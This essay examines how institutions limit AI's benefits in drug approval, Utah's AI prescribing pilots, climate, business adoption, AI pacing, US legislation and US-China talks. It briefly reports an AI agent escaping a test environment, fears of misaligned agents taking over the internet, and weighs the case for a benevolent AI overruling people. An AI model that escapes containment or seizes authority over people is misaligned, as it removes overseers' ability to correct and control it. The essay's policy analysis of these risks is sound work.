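In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei argues that AI will "simply jam or overload" the drug approval system unless governments reform it. Regulators in the United States and Europe require many stages of testing because most drug candidates have failed, and he expects AI to produce many more that work. He wants stricter testing of AI models, but for medicine he worries more about regulators holding up progress.

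A queue of drug applications can grow quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency can review 50 drugs a year and AI raises the number of applications to 100 a year. The backlog would grow by 50 a year, and after five years a new application would wait five years before its review began. AI could help with reviewing too, but trials need patients, and more drugs would compete for the same ones.

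Some of Amodei's remedies would save time without losing knowledge. An agency could decide now what evidence it needs before it accepts a computer's prediction of whether a drug is toxic. Companies could then stop unnecessary animal tests as soon as the predictions met that standard. Amodei also expects AI to design drugs with larger effects, which need smaller trials. The number of patients required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many.

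His other proposals would make trials faster but less informative. A synthetic control arm replaces the patients on a placebo with a prediction of how they would have done, based on earlier patients' records. If those earlier patients were sicker than the ones in the trial, a useless drug will look effective. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the result they care about, such as a blood test in place of survival. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. A trial then found that patients taking two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

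AI may become much better at predicting which surrogates are reliable. But regulators could not sensibly rely on its predictions until someone had compared them with the results of long trials, and Amodei runs a company that would profit if regulators did so sooner. His argument is most convincing about queues and duplicate tests, and least convincing about measuring whether patients live longer.

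### Prescribing in Utah

Utah's approach to AI prescribing suggests that a regulator can move quickly without giving up all its checks. The state's AI office can relax particular rules for a company that signs an agreement with it. The head of the office told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the office wanted to let companies proceed "without waiting years and years" while still protecting the public.

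The first such agreement on prescribing lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, though not for addictive drugs. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, says that patients pay $4 and that a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10 per cent. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each one after it is issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

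These stages give useful but limited information. If doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If they find none in 500, it could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, doctors would have to check about 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error, which would take 300,000 renewals if they sampled 10 per cent. The later sampling is therefore more useful for detecting rare harms than the first 250 checks.

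About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. A doctor still had to authorise every renewal. The office had heard that patients liked getting help in several languages at any hour, but it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits" because it had chosen to measure safety first.

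### Emissions that AI could avoid

Two widely cited estimates suggest that AI could cut far more emissions than it adds. Both depend on how many people and firms use it to cut emissions.

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that existing applications of AI could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, a little under 4 per cent of this year's fossil emissions. The applications include running factories and buildings more efficiently, planning transport and finding gas leaks. The estimate assumes that they spread widely, but the agency warned that there was no momentum to ensure this. It named obstacles including regulation and a lack of data, equipment and skills, and said the total effect could be marginal unless these were overcome.

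The economist Nicholas Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues (2025) reached a larger figure in *Green and intelligent*. They estimated that AI could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035 in just three sectors:

- **Electricity:** 1.8 billion tonnes, mainly through better management of grids and renewable power.
- **Food:** 0.9 to 3.0 billion tonnes, through cheaper and tastier substitutes for meat and dairy products.
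- **Cars:** 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes, through faster adoption of electric vehicles and more sharing of vehicles.

Almost all the uncertainty in the total comes from food, where the savings depend on what people choose to eat and what governments let them buy. Italy and several American states have banned the sale of cultured meat. Stern and his colleagues expect the savings only if governments direct AI towards these uses.

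Data centres use electricity whether or not anyone adopts the climate applications. The International Energy Agency reported in 2026 that their consumption grew by 17 per cent in 2025, to about 485 terawatt-hours, and it expects roughly 950 in 2030. In its 2025 report, it expected them to cause about 300 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, or 500 million if AI grows especially fast. To offset those emissions, the climate applications would have to achieve 21 to 36 per cent of their estimated potential. Stern and his colleagues estimate AI's own emissions at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, so by their figures the range is 7 to 50 per cent.

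Neither estimate includes a major scientific breakthrough, such as a far cheaper way to make steel or capture carbon, so both could be too low. But cheap solar power has spread for years while global emissions have barely changed, which is a reason to doubt estimates that assume adoption.

### Companies and aid projects

Companies can adopt AI without a treaty or a clinical trial, and have a strong reason to if it makes them money. Yet in McKinsey's August 2026 report, *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent. About a quarter of American businesses were using AI, including more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026.

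McKinsey's figure shows how many companies noticed an effect, not how large it was, so the effect could have doubled at every company in the 37 per cent without changing the share. Profit can also be a poor measure of usefulness. If all the firms in an industry save money with AI and compete by cutting prices, their customers gain but their profits stay the same.

Aid projects often serve people who can't pay, so they lack even a profit incentive. Deepak Varuvel Dennison and Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University discussed such projects in a 2026 essay for the news site Rest of World. According to Developments Today's *The strongest critique of “AI will fix it” is not anti-technology*, they accept that AI can raise productivity but argue that deploying it in a poor community does not by itself solve the community's problems. A system can fail because it handles the local language badly, people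 don't trust it, or nobody is there to act on its advice. The AI tutoring trials fit this argument, since the programmes with large gains in poor countries mostly relied on teachers or other staff.

Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) note that earlier research found limited evidence of tangible benefits from "AI for social good" projects, many of which ran into trouble when people tried to deploy or sustain them. This does not show that most of the projects failed, because their benefits may not have been measured. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, and the Agency Fund are running a programme that supports and evaluates AI services, including nutrition coaching and advice to farmers. The evaluations could provide some of the missing measurements.

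Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, blames part of the problem on the distance between the people who build AI systems and the officials who decide whether to use them. Builders misunderstand local conditions, and officials have no good way to judge risks and benefits. The organisation thinks funding advisers for builders is promising. It is less sure about funding advisers for governments, because there is no good evidence that they help.

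### Short of institutions, or simply early

One reading of this record is that institutions are now the limiting factor. AI's effects are largest in mathematics, where hardly anyone can block a result, and smallest or least certain where results depend on regulators, managers or customers.

But mathematical work is also easier for a computer to check than work in the other fields. A company can train a model on millions of proofs and learn immediately which are correct, while a biologist may wait a year to learn whether a drug helped. AI may therefore be better at mathematics than at biology or running a business. If so, capability is still scarce in those fields, and removing every regulation would achieve less than people hope.

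The other reading is that it is too early to expect much. Companies surveyed in mid-2026 had mostly built their procedures around weaker models, and Utah's pilots had barely begun. Factories similarly took decades to benefit fully from electricity. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories. As the economic historian Paul David showed in 1990, the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and given each machine its own motor.

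The history of electricity partly supports both readings, because factories had to reorganise before they could benefit fully. But owners profited from reorganising, so they eventually did it without being told to. Most companies will probably do the same with AI, and their delay is a sign of slow learning more than of a permanent obstacle. Change is less likely at a coal plant that still makes money or in an aid project whose users cannot pay, because the people who must act may never gain enough by acting.

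Several kinds of data could separate these explanations over the next few years.

Researchers could follow the same companies over time and compare them by how long they have used AI. If companies simply need more time with AI, output per worker should rise with each year of use in most industries. If it rises only after licensing or employment rules change, institutions were the obstacle. The share McKinsey reports each year is too imprecise for this test, because in a survey of 2,000 companies chance alone can move it by two percentage points either way.

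About 30 per cent of drugs have historically passed Phase II trials, which first test whether a drug works. If AI-designed drugs do no better, knowledge of biology is still the limiting factor. If they do much better but reach patients sooner only in countries that reform their approval systems, the limiting factor is institutions. If approval times fall everywhere without reform, that would suggest the system only needed time to adjust.

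Utah, which allows AI to prescribe, could be compared with similar states that do not, using records of missed medicines and hospital visits. A clear improvement in Utah would show that licensing rules had prevented patients from benefiting. No improvement would suggest that a lack of prescriptions had not been keeping patients from getting better.

**Energy.** A building's owner can install AI controls without asking anyone, but running a power grid with AI requires consent from a utility and often a regulator. If AI spreads quickly in buildings but not in grids with equally good software, the need for consent is probably the main obstacle, whereas a similar pace in both would mean that it is not.

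## Benefits of alignment that depend on institutions

If alignment research succeeds in making every powerful AI intent-aligned, the people directing each one will decide what happens next. A steel company that asks its AI to cut costs might get a plan to close its dirtiest furnace, or a plan to lobby against a carbon tax. A benevolent AI would refuse to help with the lobbying, but the company could still hire human lobbyists and keep the furnace. A benevolent AI would solve many more problems if it could also overrule people.

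In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could fit a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Sped up tenfold, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Besides AI taking over, the "grand challenges" they say this progress could bring include new weapons of mass destruction, a small group seizing power, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

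MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could leave some of these challenges to an aligned superintelligence, but argue that others will arrive before it does or will be easier to settle early. Rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but a clear leader has little reason to. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming the Moon, fits this argument because governments agreed to it two years before anyone landed there. However, those governments gave up something none of them could yet use, while the leading AI companies and governments already have a lot to give up.

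### Rule by a benevolent AI

The case for giving a benevolent AI authority starts from the harm deadlock causes. In the earlier example of ten countries, none contributes and all end up with nothing, although each would gain 6 if all ten contributed. An AI with authority over them could order the contributions and punish refusal. It could also close a coal plant and tax the people who benefit to compensate the owner. Voters already accept some rule by unelected experts. Central banks set interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections, and constitutional courts strike down popular laws. A supporter could describe a benevolent AI as a better informed and less corruptible version of these institutions.

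Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, cites a colleague's report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei disputed the report and rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If the companies keep to these positions, they will not provide the benefits that require an AI ruler.

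One objection to such a ruler is that it would lack legitimacy. Parliaments can replace central bankers and rewrite their powers. Villagers who lose their homes to a dam may grudgingly accept the decision of a government they can vote out. They have less reason to accept it from an AI, even if the dam does more good than harm, because they had no say in the decision and will have no say in later ones.

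Permanent rule can also make mistakes permanent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human government gets 30 of every 100 large decisions wrong and reverses each mistake after five years, while an AI gets one wrong and nobody can reverse it. If each mistake does one unit of harm per year, the government's mistakes do 150 units in total. The AI's single mistake would take 150 years to do as much, so the AI would be the better ruler until then. But a mistake about values, such as giving too little weight to freedom, would affect many decisions at once, and the AI would have no reason to see it as a mistake. If that mistake made 30 of the 100 decisions wrong, the AI's total harm would exceed the government's from the sixth year.

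Governments would also have to agree to the arrangement, and the most powerful ones have the most to lose. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Americans would have given up their bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was developing its own bomb, wanted the American ones destroyed first, and the plan failed. Governments would have to give up far more to an AI ruler. If they refused, it could take power only by force or deceit, which an AI that respected the law would not use.

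Giving an AI narrower authority is easier to defend. Governments could let it settle disputes under a single treaty for ten years, with a right of appeal, and then decide whether to renew its mandate. But this would help only with problems on which governments had already agreed to accept binding decisions.

### What each benefit requires

Without an AI ruler, each of the main promised benefits depends on people who may gain by refusing to cooperate.

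| Benefit | What capability supplies | Who else must act | What they gain by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures reaching the poor | The drug, and perhaps cheap manufacture | Patent owners, donors and health ministries | Higher prices or lower spending |
| Shared income | Much greater output | Governments and owners of AI companies | Untaxed profits, or investment from abroad |
| Prevention of misuse | Filters, detection and defences | Every developer and many laboratories | More customers and lower costs |
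| Limits on those who control AI | Records and automatic audits | The people in control | Power |
| Peace between states | Monitoring and better proposals | Rival governments | A military advantage |
| Restraint in the race to build AI | Tests for dangerous abilities | Every leading company and its government | A lead over the others |

**Cures.** Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI-designed drug costs $5 per patient to make and the company sells it to a million patients in rich countries for $1,000 each. The company could make another $50 million by selling it to ten million poor patients for $10 each. But if 6 per cent of the rich patients then bought the drug at the lower price, the company would lose about $59 million, more than it gained from the new sales. An AI that served only the company's profits would therefore advise it not to sell to the poor. Regulators could keep the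 two markets apart, or donors could pay for a licence. Both lower prices and donors' money were necessary for HIV treatment in Africa.

A government can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, if it has the power to tax those profits. Most countries have no leading AI company, and multinationals can move profits to tax havens. To discourage this, more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals. In 2025, after the United States threatened retaliatory taxes, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules. Voters in rich countries may still insist on sharing the gains, but workers could not press for this by striking if their labour were no longer needed.

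**Misuse.** Intent alignment alone does not prevent misuse, because an obedient AI will also obey a terrorist. Developers therefore add filters that block dangerous requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters improve, which has delayed some launches. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker filters in the meantime, it can win the customers, and the terrorist can use that model instead.

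**Limits on those who control AI.** Many limits on governments have been practical. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White) points out that building a legal case takes effort and that investigators can pursue only so many people at once, which has protected citizens from vindictive prosecutions. AI removes much of that effort. The paper proposes permanent records of the decisions officials make with AI, and public legal models that would let citizens contest those decisions at a similar speed and cost.

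AI can also replace people who might refuse an order. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people demonstrated against the East German government, and the security forces did not fire on them. A police force of intent-aligned AIs would have done whatever its leaders wanted. Developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders, but a law requiring this would have to be passed by the people it would restrain. The American government can already restrain a company quickly. Weyl and his co-authors describe how it ordered Anthropic in mid-2026 to cut off foreigners' access to its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for everyone within hours. It is less clear who could restrain a government that quickly.

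**Peace.** In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would be difficult to verify, because governments can use satellites to count missile silos but not to tell whether an officer considered a target carefully or merely pressed a button. If fully automatic weapons react faster, each side has a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

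### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic is already testing restraint in building AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several voluntary steps and called for a law to slow the whole industry. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

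The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modelled the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The gain is small because research continues during a pause in pretraining.

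Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The rule has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies again with each new model. These estimates come from an uncertain forecasting model of something that has never happened, so the difference between the two policies is more informative than the exact number of days.

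Competition also limits what one company can achieve. In a hypothetical example, three American companies would reach a dangerous capability after 24, 26 and 28 months, and a Chinese company after 33.

| Who slows down | First to reach the capability | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | American leader, month 24 | None |
| American leader, by 6 months | Second American company, month 26 | 2 months |
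| All three American companies, by 6 months | American leader, month 30 | 6 months |
| All three American companies, by 12 months | Chinese company, month 33 | 9 months |
| All four companies, by 12 months | American leader, month 36 | 12 months |

Acting alone, the leading company can gain no more time than its lead over the second company. This example assumes that the companies do not influence one another, but Amodei thinks they do. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a safety practice is possible and others adopt it to attract staff and customers. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. But he admits that this works best for a company at the front, and that staying there speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, a blogger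 who writes about AI, calls this a bad trade-off in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained why a company that fears AI might keep building it. Suppose the company sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI first and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake. If two companies each believe this about themselves, neither stops, even if both think that slowing down together would raise the chance to 90 per cent.

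Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs, and outsiders cannot tell from an announcement. OpenAI's pause raises similar questions. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI now wants companies to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, but it has not proposed where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

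### What binding rules would add

A law can slow every company at once, so none of them loses ground to domestic competitors by obeying. It can also give inspectors access, and it still applies if a company changes its mind. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a scheme in which all developers pause related work when one developer's model fails a safety test, and resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. Competition law could be an obstacle to a private agreement like this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

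By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let a federal AI agency limit how fast capabilities grow. The agency could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

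Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. The government could issue emergency orders under it almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, which means July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Congress has also been slow with less ambitious measures. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

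Companies have a stake in what the rules say as well as in whether rules exist. Hashim (2026) judged in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Six weeks after that draft leaked, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The change is welcome if it lasts, but a regulator that relied on companies to draft its rules would be vulnerable if they changed their position again.

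### Talks between the United States and China

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. If the US slowed down for that long, it would lose its whole lead unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

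Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years and therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, try hard to negotiate a deal, and resume slowly if China insisted on racing. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement depends on how long alignment will take, which nobody knows. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's preferred scenario puts an international deal first.

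The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the title of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On 19 November, at their third summit of the year, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

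A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other could stop one from mistaking an accident for an attack, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to do after the Cuban missile crisis. It would not change what either country gains by racing to build AI. To change that, the countries would need an agreement with a penalty for breaking it and a way for each to check what the other was training.

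The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the November summit. The tighter restrictions could lengthen the American lead and make a domestic slowdown safer, but they also give China less reason to accept a pause that would keep it in second place. The Montreal Protocol suggests another use for chip exports. If only countries that accepted inspections could buy advanced chips, joining would benefit a country more than staying out. China might still refuse if it expected to make equally good chips of its own, and the United States would have to accept inspections too.

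### Research and "reverse alignment"

Research is the usual response to the problems that would remain after alignment. Dickens, in *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, lists eight of these problems, including misuse, permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and moral error. He argues that if transformative AI arrives within ten years, research will not solve them in time, since comparable philosophical problems have seen little progress in 300 years. Failing to solve even one could be catastrophic. If researchers had an independent 80 per cent chance of solving each problem, they would have only a 17 per cent chance of solving all eight.

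The chances are probably not independent, because a well-run government or a wise AI would help with several of the problems. A commenter objected that few of the problems are philosophical, and that animal welfare, for example, is more about governance. The criticism is fair, but research still wouldn't be enough. Dickens notes that nearly all moral philosophers think factory farming is wrong, and it continues anyway.

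Another commenter replied that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the remaining problems itself. Dickens answered that an AI that does what people want would not solve them, and that almost nobody is working on one that would act ethically regardless of what people want. He doubts that a pause is achievable but has even less confidence in the alternatives.

Weyl and his co-authors put their hopes in institutions instead. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI would do less good than it could, or cause serious harm, in a society unprepared for it. They call the missing preparation "reverse alignment", meaning the redesign of institutions, norms and skills so that people can use AI safely and share its benefits. They warn of three outcomes without it:

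- productivity without prosperity, if work changes faster than people can retrain or bargain;
- execution without verification, if producing text and code costs almost nothing but checking it still takes people's time;
- capacity without constraint, if AI makes states more powerful without strengthening the right to appeal.

The paper's historical examples include the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where 44 countries agreed on new rules and institutions for the world economy, and Taiwan's online consultations, which are used to find statements that divided groups can both support. These are mostly successes picked in hindsight, and Bretton Woods followed a depression and took place during a world war, when governments had unusually strong reasons to agree. The paper also acknowledges failures, including "smart city" projects that mostly struggled to deliver and identity checks in India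 that caused poor people to lose their rations. Its proposals rely on broad coalitions, which suit problems where most participants stand to gain but are less useful against a company or government that gains by refusing to cooperate.

AI advice may arrive in time to help with all of this. Dickens considers a version of this idea in which people develop AI of roughly human ability, use it to work on the remaining problems, and only then build superintelligence. He objects that AI will be better at AI research than at philosophy, so superintelligence would come first unless people paused. Developers can measure whether a new model is more capable, but nobody can reliably grade philosophical work at the highest level. He writes that experts can tell Kant from an undergraduate, but it is less clear that they can judge whether Kant is better than Hume.

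Much of the advice needed is more practical than philosophical. AI could help write the SAFE AI Act's safety standards, which might shorten the 18-month wait, or design verification methods that neither the United States nor China can easily cheat. Amodei's proposed law would also give this work a head start. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones, but they could still use it for standards and verification. Congress would first have to pass the law, and the two governments would have to accept the inspections.

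## Surveys and experiments on whether expecting a fix weakens present effort

A head start of 60 to 90 days would help only if companies and governments used it well. The same is true of the time that Weinberg expected technological fixes to provide, which he called "the precious commodity that converts violent social revolution into acceptable social evolution". Critics fear that people will instead postpone harder changes because a fix has been promised. Both could be right, because a fix can give people time once it works but lead them to wait while they only expect it.

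### What people do with the time

Norman Borlaug, who bred the wheat behind the Green Revolution, said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the Green Revolution had won a "breathing space" of about three decades, in which countries had to slow population growth. Birth rates then fell across most of Asia and Latin America. In the United States, by contrast, utilities can store spent nuclear fuel beside their reactors for decades in steel and concrete casks, and Congress has chosen no new permanent site since the government abandoned Yucca Mountain in 2010.

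A fix can also reduce the pressure for change. One of Weinberg's examples, which he admitted was fanciful, was to give an air conditioner and free electricity to every black family in Watts, the Los Angeles district where riots broke out in 1965. The theory was that race riots follow hot weather. If the air conditioners had prevented riots, the city would have had less reason to address residents' complaints about police and housing.

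*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) uses an economic model to explore how buying time on climate change could fail. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but it would leave carbon dioxide in the air, so warming would return quickly if it stopped. In the model, this cooling lowers the optimal carbon tax, which raises emissions and slows the switch to clean energy. Geoengineering also delays research on carbon removal until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with about 430 today.

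Ending the geoengineering safely would be difficult. If the world emitted 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and removed 10 billion, the total in the air would keep growing, ignoring what oceans and forests absorb. Removal would have to exceed 20 billion tonnes for the total to fall, and cheap removal would encourage new emissions. But some loss of effort in the model is reasonable, because each tonne does less damage on a cooler planet. Reduced effort is a mistake only if the fix fails, stops or never arrives.

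### Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave a well-known recent example of relying on a future fix. At an AI summit in Washington in 2024, someone asked him whether the industry could meet AI's energy needs without missing conservation targets. TechSpot reports that he recommended better batteries and power lines but expected AI's demand to exceed the savings. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

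Schmidt was arguing against limits on AI's energy use, and he did not say that everyone else should stop cutting emissions. Limits on AI alone would not be enough to meet climate goals, because the International Energy Agency expects data centres to emit 300 million tonnes in 2035, less than 1 per cent of present fossil emissions. Schmidt's bet would do more harm if governments used it as an excuse to neglect the rest.

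Schmidt's own explanation gives a reason to doubt his bet on AI. If the world is missing its climate goals because it isn't organised, an invention will help only as far as it needs less organisation, as cheap solar panels did, or helps people organise. In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI. He also argues that chatbots use most of the power, while more specialised AI is more likely to help the climate. He complained that AI's promised breakthroughs had not materialised, which is no longer true, at least in mathematics. The harm to the climate was already visible, however. Elsayed-Ali (2025) noted that Google's emissions had risen by 48 per cent and Microsoft's by 29 per cent while both companies advertised AI's help with sustainability.

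### Promises in climate policy

Climate policy has relied on future technology before. McLaren and Markusson's *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* divides the history of climate policy into five phases, each with its own way of stating the target and its own favoured technologies. The paper's examples come mainly from Britain.

| Summit | How negotiators framed the target | Promised technologies | What followed |
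|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable greenhouse gas levels | Efficiency, forests, nuclear power | Britain completed only one more nuclear plant |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts by a date | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at fossil plants | Some switching from coal to gas; capture barely left the laboratory |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A concentration in the air | Carbon capture, increasingly with bioenergy | Very few plants |
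| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A total budget of emissions | Bioenergy with carbon capture | Almost none |
| Paris, 2015 | A temperature limit | More ways to remove carbon | Unproven methods |

Bioenergy with carbon capture means growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. It became important in computer models before anyone had built much of it. The models calculate the cheapest way to reach a target, and they discount future costs, counting them as smaller than present ones. In an invented example, avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $50 today and removing a tonne in 50 years costs $300. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the future removal counts as only $26, so the cheapest plan in the model is to emit now and remove later, but this result doesn't account for whether anyone will build the machines.

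McLaren and Markusson conclude that each promise made it easier to put off unpopular measures, often without anyone intending this. Companies built new fossil plants on the promise that they were "ready" for carbon capture. This history is good evidence that governments and modellers relied on technologies that did not arrive, but weaker evidence that the promises caused the delay, because politicians who did not want to raise fuel prices might have found another excuse. Britain has also roughly halved its emissions since 1990, partly by replacing coal, so the promises did not prevent large cuts there. Solar power, a promise that came true, has little place in this history.

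### Experiments on carbon removal and solar geoengineering

Critics fear that expecting a technological fix weakens present effort. Economists call this effect moral hazard, a term from insurance. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* gives the example of a shopkeeper who is well insured against theft and so takes less care to lock up. Researchers can test for moral hazard by telling randomly chosen people about a climate technology and measuring whether they become less willing to cut emissions.

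Most of these experiments have found little or no effect:

- Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested a representative sample of 2,284 Americans, looking at their choices as well as their stated opinions. They found no significant moral hazard. They also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter and not merely too small to detect, and it supported the absence of an effect.
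- Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, ran an experiment with about 340,000 people on Facebook. Messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal mostly made people neither more nor less willing to support a large American environmental charity than ordinary climate messages did. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and wording.
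- Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025), in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, gave 2,123 American voters different descriptions of solar geoengineering. Calling it a substitute for cutting emissions, instead of a complement, raised the share of Democrats who wanted geoengineering alone from 5 to 7 per cent. Warning of moral hazard raised the share who wanted only emission cuts from 25 to 27 per cent. Republicans' preferences hardly changed.

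Some studies find moral hazard. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues reported in 2017 that Americans who read about carbon removal saw climate change as less of a threat, which slightly reduced their support for policies to cut emissions.

Other studies find the opposite. In 2016, Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz published a German experiment with more than 650 people. Those who learned about solar geoengineering did more to offset emissions than those who did not, apparently because the idea alarmed them. Players in a laboratory game about climate risk also invested more in cutting emissions, on average, when solar geoengineering was an option. Weinberg had noticed another way a fix can increase concern. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not offered such a neat solution.

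The public therefore seems unlikely to give up on cutting emissions after hearing about a possible fix. But a single message is a weak treatment compared with years of promises. The experiments also did not test governments and modellers, whom McLaren and Markusson's argument concerns. Who delivers a message may also matter more than what it says. Magistro and colleagues found that support for solar geoengineering rose by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale when the information came from someone in the voter's own party. A party leader who presented a fix as a reason to wait might have more influence than a researcher's leaflet.

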